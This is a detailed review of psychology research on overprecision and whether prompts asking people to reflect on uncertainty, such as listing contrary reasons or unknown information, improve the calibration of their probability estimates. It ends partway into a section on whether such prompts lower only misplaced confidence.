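# Whether asking people to reflect on their uncertainty reduces overprecision in probability estimates

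## What overprecision is and how it is measured

Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. Researchers usually demonstrate it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some number, such as the length of the Nile. If people judged their own knowledge correctly, about 90% of these ranges would contain the true figure. In many experiments only about half do, and sometimes fewer.

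One simple possible remedy is an uncertainty prompt, which is any instruction or question that asks people to think about what they do not know, or how they could be wrong, before or while they judge. It is not obvious that such prompts should work. In one of the earliest studies of these ranges, Alpert and Raiffa implored their subjects to move the ends of their ranges outwards ("For heaven's sake, Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!"), but the ranges stayed too narrow.

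*Overconfidence in Probability Distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues, 2023) gives several possible reasons for overprecision. People may think the world varies less than it does, or that they know more than they do. They may also be well aware of their ignorance but not know how to express it in numbers, in which case they learn nothing new from being reminded of it.

A prompt to reflect on uncertainty might lead someone to change their answer, state a lower probability, report feeling less sure, or give a wider range, and any of these can happen without the others. Lower confidence is not always an improvement. If a person who says 80% is right 80% of the time, a prompt that leads her to say 70% instead makes her less well calibrated.

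### Three forms of overconfidence

Researchers long used "overconfidence" for several different errors. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separated three of them. Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, as when a student believes he answered five quiz questions correctly but got three. Overplacement is an exaggerated belief that one did better than other people, as when a student guesses that her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure that one's beliefs are correct, and people can be too sure even of a low estimate of their own performance. In Moore and Healy's example, 100 students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below 5 on a ten-question quiz, but 20 of them scored above 5.

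The three errors do not increase and decrease together. Moore and Healy gave 82 participants 18 short trivia quizzes each and asked them to predict their own scores and the score of a randomly chosen earlier participant. On the hard quizzes, people scored 0.71 out of ten on average and thought they had scored 1.50, but rated themselves too low relative to the other person. On the easy quizzes, they slightly underestimated their own scores but rated themselves too high relative to the other person.

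Participants were overprecise at every level of difficulty. They assigned probabilities to the eleven possible scores, and the range to which they gave about 90% contained the actual score only 73.1% of the time. The figure was 55.1% before they had seen the quiz and 85.6% just after they had taken it. Moore and Healy explain the other two errors as sensible guessing from poor information, but they concede that their theory does little to explain when overprecision occurs. A treatment that makes people more modest about their abilities may therefore leave their overprecision unchanged.

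### Ways of measuring it

The simplest measure is the overconfidence score, which is the average stated probability of being right minus the percentage of answers that are right. In *Overprecision increases subsequent surprise*, Moore and Schatz (2020) asked 446 online workers to guess strangers' weights from photographs, then state the chance that each guess was within ten pounds. The average stated chance was 66%, but 36% of the guesses were that close, so the overconfidence score was 30 percentage points.

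The score has two weaknesses. With two-option questions, it cannot separate overprecision from overestimation, as Moore and Healy point out. Someone who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur rather than a precious stone overrates both her knowledge and her performance on that item. The score is also an average, so opposite errors cancel. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of how well people judge whether videos are AI-generated, certainty exceeded correctness by only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, but individual participants' scores had a standard deviation of 0.205. Some of that spread would arise by chance in any finite test, but a mean near zero is compatible with many people being too sure and many others not sure enough.

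For numerical questions, researchers more often use the hit rate, the share of a person's intervals that contain the true value. Someone who gives ten 90% intervals and captures the true value in five has a hit rate of 50%. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, asked for 95% intervals on 42 general-knowledge questions and found a hit rate of 43%. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, found much less overprecision when people assigned probabilities to ready-made intervals, so the result depends partly on the question format. A person can also improve their hit rate either by widening their intervals or by moving them closer to the truth. Only widening changes how much uncertainty the person expresses, so a study of uncertainty prompts needs to record widths and midpoints as well as hits.

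A confidence rating records how sure a person feels, on a scale such as 1 ("not at all confident") to 7 ("extremely confident"). Ratings are easy to give, but they have no objective benchmark. If a prompt moves someone's rating from 6 to 5, she feels less sure, but researchers cannot tell whether 6 was too high.

Confidence ratings also agree poorly with the other measures. In a second study, Moore and Schatz asked 115 people to guess weights and the numbers on bingo balls, and to give 50% intervals and confidence ratings. The intervals contained the truth about two-thirds of the time for both kinds of question, so they were too wide, which is rare in this literature. But people reported more confidence about the weights (5.42) than about the balls (4.82), and wider intervals went with higher, not lower, ratings (r = 0.28). Li (2024), in a research poster on overconfidence as a personality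 trait, also reports that different measures of precision correlate less than they should.

People's behavior can also show how certain they are. Albert Mannes and Don Moore measured certainty this way in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* (2013), and the Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* describes the design. Participants estimated the local high temperature on randomly selected days and earned lottery tickets for accuracy. In some rounds, errors in either direction counted equally. In others, only correct guesses and overestimates earned tickets, or only correct guesses and underestimates did. When overestimates earn tickets but underestimates don't, a sensible person raises her guess, and raises it more the less she knows.

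Participants shifted their guesses in the right direction, but not as far as they should have given how much they knew. They shifted them far enough only when the researchers gave them false feedback that made their errors look 2.5 times as large as they were.

A major advantage of this design is that participants don't have to understand what a 90% interval is. However, it relies on an assumption about what people want. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, a set of 16 studies, presents evidence that people often care more about being almost exactly right than about keeping their average error small. Someone with that preference might adjust her guess too little even if she has a good sense of how uncertain she is.

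### Ignorance, chance and the width of an estimate

Judging whether an interval is too narrow requires knowing how wide it should be, which depends on two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a person's lack of knowledge about something knowable in principle. Soll and colleagues use the year of Mozart's birth as an example, since it has one right answer that the person guessing may not know. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance or variation in the world, and it remains even when the odds are known. For example, someone who knows that two fair dice total 7 with probability 6/36 still can't predict a 7 with any more certainty than that.

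Most practical questions involve both real variation and incomplete knowledge of that variation. For example, commute times differ among workers in Philadelphia, and a person asked to estimate how long a randomly chosen worker takes to get to work has only an imperfect idea of how they differ.

The two have to be combined. Suppose someone must predict the high temperature on a random March day in an unfamiliar city. Temperatures there vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 degrees around the March average. The forecaster does not know that average, and her best guess of it has a standard deviation of 10 degrees as well. If both follow a bell curve and are independent of each other, their variances add:

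total standard deviation = √(10² + 10²) ≈ 14.1 degrees

Since 90% of a bell curve lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its centre, the right 90% interval is the forecaster's best guess plus or minus about 23 degrees. If she treats her best guess of the average as the true average, she will use only the weather's standard deviation of 10 degrees and give plus or minus 16.4. Over many such questions, her intervals will contain only about 76% of outcomes. She is right about how much the weather varies, so the whole shortfall comes from ignoring her uncertainty about the average. If that uncertainty were twice as large, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, the same interval would contain about 54%.

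This is why, as Soll and colleagues put it, a well-calibrated person must give a wider distribution than the one the Census Bureau knows. It also explains an odd earlier finding they discuss from Moore, Carter and Yang (2015), who had people predict where balls would land after bouncing down a board of pegs. The predictions were more spread out than the true distribution of landings, but people's intervals were still too narrow to be calibrated. People had apparently allowed for their ignorance, but not enough.

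The general rule covers single probabilities as well as intervals. A probability is the average over the possibilities one cannot rule out, weighted by one's credence in each:

P(event) = the sum, over all possibilities, of credence in the possibility × P(event if that possibility is true)

Dorst (2020), in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, describes an urn that holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. If someone draws a coin and tosses it, the probability of heads is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 60%, although no coin in the urn has a 60% chance of landing heads.

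The rule can move a probability up or down, and towards or away from 50%. For example, a traveller may think her train is cancelled one day in a hundred, and then remember that a strike may be on. If she gives the strike a 10% chance, and cancellation during a strike a 30% chance, her estimate should rise to 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. A different neglected possibility might have lowered it. Whether a good uncertainty prompt should raise or lower a probability estimate therefore depends on what the person had neglected, whereas an interval like the forecaster's should widen to include any ignorance the person had left out.

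Dorst also uses the urn to argue that a person can be badly calibrated without having made a mistake. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the statements prove true. If someone draws one coin and tosses it 100 times, a person who says 60% for each toss will be right every time or wrong every time, and so will be badly miscalibrated. Real quizzes are less extreme, but a batch of questions can mislead people in the same way, and then even careful people will look overconfident. Experiments on prompts partly avoid this problem when researchers randomly assign people to a prompt or no prompt and give both groups the same questions. Both groups then face the same misleading questions, so a difference in confidence between them is due to the prompt. Whether the less confident group is better off may still depend on which questions the researchers picked.

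### Are narrow intervals a mistake at all?

Yaniv and Foster argued that people have a good reason to give narrow intervals, because estimates are normally meant for someone else to use, and that person wants them to be informative as well as accurate. In an earlier experiment, they told people that the United Nations had 159 members in 1987 and asked which of two estimates was better, 140–150 or 50–300. Ninety percent chose 140–150, although it excludes the true number. Yaniv and Foster also calculated how much wider people's 95% intervals would have to be to contain the true value 95% of the time, and the median was 17 times as wide. Making an interval even five times as wide turns an estimate of 200 to 260 million for the US population into one of 80 to 380 million, which is not much use.

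Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) built a theory of guessing on this trade-off in *Good Guesses* and applied it to overprecision in a later essay. They argue that people asked for an interval take it as a request for a guess and more or less ignore the unfamiliar phrase "90% confidence". This would explain why people give intervals of much the same width whatever confidence level the experimenter names. It would also explain why, in one study they cite, people who had just given ten 90% intervals estimated that only about six contained the truth. In another study, 80% intervals contained the truth 39% of the time when people gave them directly and 57% of the time when they gave each end as a separate answer. The theory fits this result because, when people give one end at a time, a number closer to the middle is no more informative than one further out. Dorst and Mandelkern also simulated agents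 with perfectly calibrated beliefs who care moderately about being informative, and the agents' intervals were far too narrow.

*Overconfidence as Truth Approximation* (Cevolani and Coraci, 2025) treats narrow intervals as a rational way of getting close to the truth. It scores an interval by the average distance of its points from the true value. Because an interval's score is the average of its points' scores, every interval contains a point that scores at least as well as the interval itself. The model therefore explains why people would give narrow intervals, but not why they give intervals at all, or why people in Yaniv and Foster's data gave wider ones where their errors were larger.

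*Predicting Overprecision in Range Estimation* (Kaesler, Welsh and Semmler, 2016) raises two objections to the trade-off explanation. It notes that earlier researchers tried changing the listener's purpose and found no effect on overprecision, and that it is unclear why an experimenter who asks for a given hit rate would seem to want something else. However, the paper's own study of 49 people gave the explanation some support, since people with a stronger dislike of unresolved questions gave narrower intervals.

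A reader of Dorst and Mandelkern's essay objected that people who understand the task and are paid for calibration have no excuse for sacrificing it. Dorst replied that most studies don't pay for calibration, and that doing so is hard because a participant could achieve a perfect 90% hit rate by giving nine intervals from zero to infinity and one absurd one. He added that a habit that works well in conversation may not be worth suspending for a small reward in a laboratory.

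Tasks without this pull towards narrow answers provide stronger evidence that overprecision is a real error. On Dorst and Mandelkern's own account, "95%" is no more informative than "50%" as an answer to "how likely is it that you are right?" Yet people guessing weights in Moore and Schatz's study reported 66% confidence and were right 36% of the time. Overprecision remained when Moore and Healy paid participants under a rule that rewards honest probabilities. In *Overconfidence in Newsvendor Orders*, overprecise beliefs accounted for almost a third of people's errors in choosing how much stock to order, a decision that doesn't inform a listener. The trade-off probably explains a good part of the low hit rates in interval studies, but it doesn't explain these errors.

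This makes it harder to interpret any experiment in which a prompt widens intervals. The participants may have come to doubt their knowledge, or they may have realised that the experimenter would prefer a safe range to a useful one and reported wider intervals without changing their beliefs. Asking them how likely their *original* interval is to contain the truth would help distinguish these explanations, since that probability should drop only if their beliefs have changed. The same question is useful when the widths do not change, because people can lose confidence in an interval and still report it, as those who expected six hits out of ten had apparently done from the start.

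## Writing down reasons why one might be wrong

### Telling people to widen their ranges

Asking people for wider ranges had some effect in Alpert and Raiffa's *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, which first circulated in 1969. Alpert and Raiffa asked students, mostly from Harvard Business School, for fractiles. A fractile is a value that a person thinks the true figure has a stated chance of falling below. If a student's 1% fractile for the length of the Nile is 1,000 miles, she thinks there is a 1% chance that the river is shorter than that. The range from the 1% fractile to the 99% fractile is a 98% interval.

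Three groups of students gave fractiles for ten quantities. Alpert and Raiffa then showed them their results, explained them, and urged the students to admit what they did not know and spread out their extreme fractiles. On ten new quantities, the students' 98% intervals contained the true value 81% of the time, up from 66%, and their 50% intervals contained it 44% of the time, up from 34%.

This gain is hard to credit to reflection, because all three groups received feedback along with the plea, and the feedback may have produced most of it. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025), a practical guide to decision making, describes calibration as something people build through habit, feedback and repetition. A student told to spread her fractiles can also do so without thinking harder about what she knows. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein raise this doubt in *Categorical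 Confidence* about the few methods that had reduced overconfidence. People may have learned from those methods which way to move their numbers without getting a better feeling for how much they knew.

Advice to widen a range also leaves open how far to widen it. Alpert and Raiffa themselves thought such advice inadequate, because people and questions vary so much. A blog post, *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), adds that someone who knows about the problem may already have widened her range, and could make it too wide by widening it again. It suggests writing down a natural range first, without trying to correct it, and then stretching it by a factor of about 1.5. The post tests this on the American football player Tom Brady's career passing yardage. A first range of 20,000 to 100,000 became 13,000 to 150,000, but the true figure, 89,214,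 was already inside the first range.

Asking people to check their ranges can backfire. In 1974, Hession and McCarthy urged 37 graduate students to make sure their 50% intervals captured half of the probability. Most of the changes the students made narrowed the intervals, and only 25% of the intervals contained the truth. Explaining the numbers more carefully doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, Plous describes an experiment in which people heard a twenty-minute lecture on odds and probabilities before answering. They still gave odds of 1000 to 1 on answers whose accuracy justified only about 5 to 1.

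### The 1980 experiments

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people the more specific task of writing down evidence against the answer they had chosen. They suspected that people rely too heavily on evidence for their chosen answer. If so, the task should bring people's confidence closer to their accuracy.

The first experiment used general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. The participants were 73 paid volunteers who had answered an advertisement in a University of Oregon student newspaper. They first answered ten questions by choosing an answer and giving a probability from 50% to 100% that it was right. For ten more questions, they filled in a table of reasons for and against each answer before choosing one. The reasons could be facts, vague memories or gut feelings.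 The volunteers also rated the strength of each reason from 1 to 7. Each of these questions took about three minutes.

The second experiment, with 200 volunteers, asked for much less writing. After 30 ordinary questions, people answered 30 more. For each of these, they chose an answer, wrote down their reasons, and then gave a probability. One group wrote the best reason supporting their choice, another wrote the best reason contradicting it, and a third wrote one of each. A contradicting reason could be a point against the chosen answer or for the rejected one.

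The table shows Koriat and colleagues' results. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary questions and the second is for questions for which participants wrote down reasons. The calibration score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the share of answers at that probability that were right, so zero is perfect.

| Reasons written | Correct answers | Average stated probability | Overconfidence score (points) | Calibration score |
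|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers (68 people) | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 9.1 → 2.8 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One supporting reason (66 people) | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 9.8 → 9.4 | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One contradicting reason (55 people) | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 7.4 → 5.2 | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each (68 people) | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 6.7 → 5.7 | 0.012 → 0.006 |

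Listing all the reasons shrank the typical gap between stated probability and accuracy from about 15 percentage points to about 7, measured by the square roots of the calibration scores. Koriat and colleagues called the result one of the best they had ever observed. The improvement was about as large as in an earlier study in which 12 people practised on 200 questions in each of 11 sessions, with feedback after every session. The volunteers who listed reasons improved without any feedback, which suggests that overconfidence isn't only a matter of putting the wrong number on a feeling of doubt.

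### Lower confidence or better answers?

The overconfidence score in the first experiment fell by 6.3 points. A rise in correct answers accounted for 4.0 of those points, and a fall in stated probability for only 2.3. If the volunteers had lowered their probabilities by the same amount but got no more questions right, they would still have been overconfident by 6.8 points. The split is uncertain because the fall in stated probability was statistically significant but the rise in correct answers was not.

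Accuracy and confidence can change separately. In 1962, Stuart Oskamp trained two groups of psychology undergraduates to judge from personality tests whether hospital patients were psychiatric or medical cases. He taught one group simple rules for telling the two types of case apart, and their accuracy rose from 67% to 73% while their average confidence stayed at 78%. He gave the other group feedback on their calibration, and their confidence fell from 78% to 74% while their accuracy stayed at 68%. Both groups became less overconfident, but only the feedback group's confidence fell.

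Someone who writes out reasons before choosing may likewise just work out the right answer, which doesn't show that she has become more aware of what she doesn't know. This was less likely in the second experiment, because people chose before they wrote, although a few crossed out their first choice. Among those who wrote a contradicting reason, correct answers rose by 1.5 points and the average stated probability fell by 0.9 points. Neither change was statistically significant, nor was the fall in the overconfidence score, but the improvement in the calibration score was.

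### The biased-search account

Koriat and colleagues divide the task into two stages. A person first searches her memory until she settles on an answer, then reviews the evidence to decide how sure she is. They propose that people favour reasons for an answer over reasons against it during the search, and neglect evidence that contradicts their choice during the review.

If people think of reasons for their answer but ignore reasons against it, asking for a supporting reason should change nothing, while asking for a contradicting reason should help. Supporting reasons did make almost no difference. This also counts against the simpler explanation that writing anything down helps by making people try harder, because supporting reasons should then have helped too.

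People also struggled to think of contradicting reasons, as one would expect if they don't normally look for them. Of the 66 people asked for a contradicting reason, 11 wrote only or mostly supporting ones. The researchers left these 11 out of the main analysis, but the improvement in calibration remained significant when they were included.

Koriat and colleagues expected the group that wrote one reason of each kind to improve, but the change was not significant. The contradicting reasons in this group were often just qualifications of the supporting ones, and they suggest that writing even one supporting reason may be enough to trigger the bias. They then asked 44 more people to write a reason for each answer before choosing, and again found no improvement.

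But the data give little evidence that the second experiment's groups really differed. The calibration score fell by 0.006 both among people who wrote only a contradicting reason and among people who wrote one supporting and one contradicting reason. Stated probabilities fell by 0.9 points in both groups, and by 0.6 points even among people who wrote only supporting reasons. The researchers tested each group against its own ordinary answers, not against the other groups, and a significant change in one group but not in another does not show that the groups differ significantly. The prediction that only contrary reasons help therefore has weaker support than the paper's summary suggests.

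In the first experiment, stated probability rose with the rated strength of the first reason for the chosen answer (r = 0.66), but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason for the rejected answer (r = 0.00) or against the chosen one (r = −0.02). This is also puzzling, because if people were weighing the contrary reasons they had written, strong ones should have lowered their confidence more than weak ones.

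Koriat and colleagues reply that having to write contrary reasons lowers people's confidence in all their answers, but that people still use supporting reasons to decide which answers they are surest of. This would explain the ratings. But the same pattern would appear if people took the request as a hint that they were too sure, a concern Fischhoff and colleagues raised.

A hint could improve calibration without making people better at telling their good answers from their bad ones. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between answers given high and low probabilities, so lowering every probability by the same amount would leave it unchanged. In the first experiment, resolution doubled from 0.009 to 0.018, which suggests that people reweighed the evidence, but the increase was not statistically significant.

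Research on hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one had known the outcome all along, provides better evidence for written reasons. Koriat and colleagues cite research in which warning people about this bias, or urging them to work harder, did not reduce it. The bias became much smaller when people wrote down how they would have explained an outcome that had not happened.

### Replications and rival explanations

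Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007), in *Option fixation*, call the 1980 result promising but report that later researchers had difficulty replicating it. They cite Fischhoff and MacGregor (1982) and Yates, Lee and Shinotsuka (1992).

Other researchers doubted that biased search was needed to explain overconfidence. Juslin, Winman and Olsson argued in 2000 that tricky questions and random error were enough. Suppose a person's private sense of probability is perfectly calibrated, but random error makes the number she reports sometimes a little too high and sometimes a little too low. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, the answers she reports as 100% certain will include some that she privately thought less likely, but none that she thought more likely. She will therefore look overconfident at the top of the scale, even though she searched her memory fairly.

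This is a good objection to treating overconfidence as proof of biased search, but it explains less well why a prompt should make a difference. Koriat and colleagues matched their question sets for difficulty and rotated them, so trickier questions in one condition can't account for the results. Writing reasons might make people's reports less erratic, but then writing supporting reasons should have had some effect too.

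Sieck and colleagues tested a related idea, that people fix on whichever answer seems more familiar and build an explanation of why it is true. If so, even a weak explanation for the other answer should reduce their confidence. In two experiments, some people judged each answer separately. They saw the question again with only one answer, imagined that it was the only one they had seen, and gave a probability from 0% to 100% that it was true, then did the same for the other answer. These people were less confident and less overconfident than those who judged only their chosen answer in the usual way.

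Nobody had asked participants to criticise their choice, so it is harder to attribute this result to a hint that they were too sure. However, the response format was different, and that alone may have affected the result. The premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why, is based on the same general idea. Researchers have since compared arguing for the rejected answer with listing missing information.

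Contrary reasons can also mislead. *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) reports 16 experiments with two-option questions, in which people who chose the more common answer were more confident than those who chose the other, even when the common answer was wrong. When most people get a question wrong, someone who has answered correctly may easily think of reasons against her answer, and writing them down could wrongly lower her confidence. The questions used in 1980 included some that only about a third of people had answered correctly, so the average effect may combine harm on some questions with larger benefits on others.

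### Considering the opposite in numerical estimates

With numerical questions, the usual version of this prompt is "consider the opposite", which asks people to suppose their first estimate was wrong and think about why. There was some reason to expect it to help with intervals, since people are less overprecise when they give each end separately. Soll and Klayman, whose research is discussed in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), suggested that thinking about each end brings more evidence to mind, much as considering the opposite does. Dorst and Mandelkern explain the effect without assuming that people think of more evidence.

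Gomilsek, Hoffrage and Marewski (2024), in *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, tested the prompt directly. The 285 online participants gave an estimate and a 90% interval for facts about ten animals, such as the brain weight of a red fox and the gestation period of an Asian elephant. They then went through all the questions again and gave a second estimate and interval for each.

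In the second round, about a third of the participants received the consider-the-opposite prompt with every question. They had to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of a few reasons why, decide whether it had been too high or too low, and make a new estimate. Another third thought of two similar animals and used those to re-estimate. The rest just gave a second estimate, which could be the same as the first. Half of each group could see their earlier answers.

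The intervals were far too narrow in both rounds. Across the six conditions, average hit rates ranged from 29.6% to 33.5% on the first estimate and from 30.5% to 34.8% on the second. Among people who considered the opposite, the hit rate fell by 1.4 percentage points if they could see their first estimate and by 0.2 points if they couldn't. Changes in the other conditions ranged from a fall of 0.9 points to a rise of 1.9. Intervals did not generally get wider either. Over all conditions, the first interval was wider for 43.2% of items and the second for 39.6%, with no substantial differences between conditions.

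The consider-the-opposite prompt got people to change their answers. Among participants who could see their first estimate, averaging it with the second left the error unchanged on about 53% of items without special instructions, mostly because the two estimates were identical, and on about 4% with the prompt. But the second estimates were, on average, slightly less accurate than the first. Herzog and Hertwig had earlier found that the average of the two estimates was closer to the truth than the first alone, and that the prompt increased this improvement. Gomilsek and colleagues found no such advantage for the prompt when they averaged over all participants, but did find one when they excluded the fifth of participants at each extreme.

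The prompt's wording may partly explain why the intervals stayed narrow. Participants were told to doubt their first estimate and then replace it, but they put the new interval around the replacement, which they were not told to doubt. They also only had to think of reasons, whereas participants in the 1980 experiments had to write them down. The study is therefore strong evidence that this particular prompt does not widen intervals, but weaker evidence about asking people to write down what could be wrong with an answer they intend to keep.

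At the end, the researchers asked participants how many of the true values they thought were inside their ranges. On average, participants said 61.7%, which was well below the 90% they had been asked to aim for but almost twice the actual hit rate.

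## Listing what one does not know

Contrary reasons are things a person already knows or can call to mind, but she may also be too sure because she has not noticed what she doesn't know. For example, someone comparing the fuel economy of two cars may choose the one that looks smaller without considering the engines. *Known unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2017) tested a prompt meant to correct this oversight, "consider the unknowns", which asks people to write down missing information that would help settle the question. These experiments are the strongest evidence that an uncertainty prompt can lower people's stated probabilities without changing their answers.

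### Why missing evidence should matter

Walters and colleagues define unknown evidence as a variable whose value a person doesn't know, but which should change her confidence if she learns it. One of their examples is Iraq before the 2003 invasion. Most American observers did not know why Saddam Hussein was refusing to cooperate with weapons inspectors. An observer who noticed this gap would have had a reason to be less sure about Iraq's weapons, even though she had learned nothing new about them.

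A missing fact could favour any of the possible answers, so Walters and colleagues expect that noticing it will generally make people's probabilities less extreme. With n options, they expect probabilities to move towards 1/n, which is what someone with no relevant knowledge would give each option (50% for two options, 25% for four). They cite two earlier studies in which people gave probabilities closer to 1/n when they knew less about the events or had had less chance to learn how often they happened.

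The rules of probability don't require people to become less confident when they notice something they don't know. Suppose someone thinks that a Lexus uses less fuel than a Nissan, then realises that she doesn't know how big the Lexus's engine is. She should become less sure if she had been assuming a small engine, surer if she had been assuming a large one, and neither if her first answer had already allowed for both. The prompt should therefore lower confidence on average only if people tend to fill gaps with assumptions that favour their chosen answer, or give what they know too much weight.

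The same pull towards 1/n would raise the estimate for an event that someone thinks is unlikely. A person who gives an accident a 1% chance, and sees two options, "accident" and "no accident", would move up towards 50%. Walters and colleagues did not test this. They asked only about the answers people had chosen, which people normally think are more likely than 1/n, so any loss of confidence counts as a move towards 1/n. Their results can't show whether people are drawn to that number or become less sure.

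Other research supports the idea that people overlook missing information. In *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003), 171 students read four comments about a bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame and paint, and others about its components, warranty, weight and ride. The students then listed the features that matter most in judging any bicycle. On average, they named 2.25 of the four features they had read about, but only 1.23 of the four the other group had read about. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which people who were not camera experts were as confident in their opinion of a camera after reading a few good things about it as after reading many.

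Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) found something similar in *The illusion of information adequacy*. Their 1,261 online participants read about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommended whether it should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. Everyone else read the neutral fact and the arguments for only one side. They rated their information just as adequate as the control group rated its own, and they were more confident in their recommendations (71 against 65 on a scale from 0 to 100).

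The people who read only half the article were more confident, but this is weak evidence that people neglect missing information. Every argument they read pointed the same way, which could itself have raised their confidence. The adequacy ratings are better evidence, although the scale also asked whether the information was relevant and believable, and half of a balanced article can be as believable as the whole.

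### Students who mentioned unknowns were less sure

Walters and colleagues began with a correlational study. They asked 134 students at the University of Colorado Boulder ten two-option questions, such as whether Andrew Jackson or Franklin Pierce was president first. The students gave a probability from 50% to 100% that each of their answers was right. For the first three questions, they also listed everything that made them more or less confident, and later rated how much each reason concerned something they knew or something they didn't. One student reasoned that America's best presidents came first and that Jackson was among the best. Another reported knowing little about Jackson.

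On those three questions, the students' average stated probability was 67.4%, and 62.2% of their answers were right. A student's average stated probability was 3.1 points lower, and her overconfidence score 3.8 points lower, for each point further towards "unknown" on the seven-point rating scale. Accuracy did not vary significantly with the rating. The ratings also predicted stated probabilities better than the balance of reasons for and against the chosen answer. That balance explained 2% of the variation between students, and adding the unknown ratings raised this to 15%.

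Walters and colleagues acknowledge that students who already felt unsure may have mentioned unknowns to explain why, so the finding doesn't show that thinking about unknowns makes people less sure. Comparing each student's own answers doesn't rule out that explanation, because a student may feel unsure about one question and not the next. In that comparison, students were also right more often on questions for which they listed more unknowns, which the researchers had not predicted. Their higher accuracy accounted for nearly half of the difference in overconfidence.

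### Two experiments with the prompt

In Study 2, Walters and colleagues tested the prompt itself on 254 people from a participant pool at the University of California, Los Angeles. Everyone answered eight questions with four options each, such as which of four countries has the highest life expectancy, and said how likely they were to be right. One group did only this. The prompt asked a second group to first write down "two pieces of missing information or two unknown factors" that would help them choose. For a question about car engines, the instructions gave the example "I don't know what a CX-5 is". The third group's prompt, "consider the alternative", was adapted from the 1980 prompt and asked for two reasons why an option they had rejected might be right.

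The questions were so hard that the group without a prompt got only 37.6% right, when guessing would have got 25%, so random error alone could have made people look overconfident. For Study 3, the researchers therefore drew 45 questions at random from a pool of 778,169, taking five from each of nine subjects. The 250 participants, members of an online survey panel with an average age of 49, each answered 20 of these questions, this time with two options. They answered ten without a prompt and then ten with one of the two prompts, assigned at random.

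The table gives the results. For Study 3, the first figure in each cell is for the ten ordinary questions and the second is for the ten with a prompt.

| Study and prompt | Average stated probability | Correct answers | Overconfidence score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 |
| Study 2, consider the unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 |
| Study 2, consider the alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 |
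| Study 3, consider the unknowns | 67.8% → 62.8% | 62.3% → 62.0% | 5.5 → 0.8 |
| Study 3, consider the alternative | 68.0% → 66.0% | 63.5% → 62.6% | 4.5 → 3.4 |

In Study 2, people who considered the unknowns had an overconfidence score 8.0 points lower than people without a prompt. Only 4.3 of those points came from lower stated probabilities. The other 3.7 came from more correct answers, although Walters and colleagues had expected the prompt not to affect which answers people chose. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, and the two groups were made up of different people, so the prompted group may just have known a little more. Without the difference in accuracy, the improvement in overconfidence would have been only about half as large. The prompted group was still very overconfident.

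Study 3 provides clearer evidence. The same people answered with and without the prompt. The prompt hardly changed their accuracy but lowered their average stated probability by 5.0 points, which accounts for the whole improvement in their overconfidence score. Asking people for contrary reasons gave a less clear result in 1980, when much of the gain came from more correct answers.

### Is it better than considering the alternative?

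The abstract of *Known Unknowns* describes the new prompt as more effective than considering the alternative. That is true if "effective" means lowering confidence. In Study 3, considering the unknowns lowered stated probabilities by 3.0 points more than considering the alternative did (p = .01), and in Study 2 the gap between the groups was 4.6 points (p = .052).

It is less clear that considering the unknowns reduces overconfidence more than considering the alternative does. In Study 2, the two prompted groups' overconfidence scores differed by only 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. In Study 3, considering the unknowns reduced overconfidence by 4.7 points and considering the alternative by 1.1, but that difference was not significant either (p = .16). Walters and colleagues also note that people remained significantly overconfident after considering the alternative but not after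 considering the unknowns. As with the groups in the 1980 experiments, that doesn't show that one prompt worked better than the other.

The prompts may suit different purposes. In Study 2, people who considered the alternative answered 6.6 percentage points more questions correctly than people without a prompt, a significant difference, and were just as confident. Walters and colleagues think that some of them found better evidence for another option and switched. A person who wants the right answer might prefer that result to a more modest probability for a wrong one. But accuracy did not improve in Study 3, so she could not count on it. (In making their case, Walters and colleagues overstate how much accuracy improved in 1980. They give it as 69.7% for people who listed reasons, but that was those people's average stated probability. They got 66.9% right.)

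The number of options may also have put the older prompt at a disadvantage in Study 2. With four options, a reason in favour of one rejected car may make that car seem likelier at the expense of the other two rejected cars, leaving the chosen one as likely as before. With two options, any probability the rejected answer gains must come from the chosen one. Considering the alternative lowered confidence slightly in Study 3 and not at all in Study 2, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

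### Does it lower only misplaced confidence?

A prompt that makes people less confident about everything will worsen their calibration on subjects where they were not overconfident. Walters and colleagues say that considering the unknowns avoids this problem, because it lowers confidence selectively.

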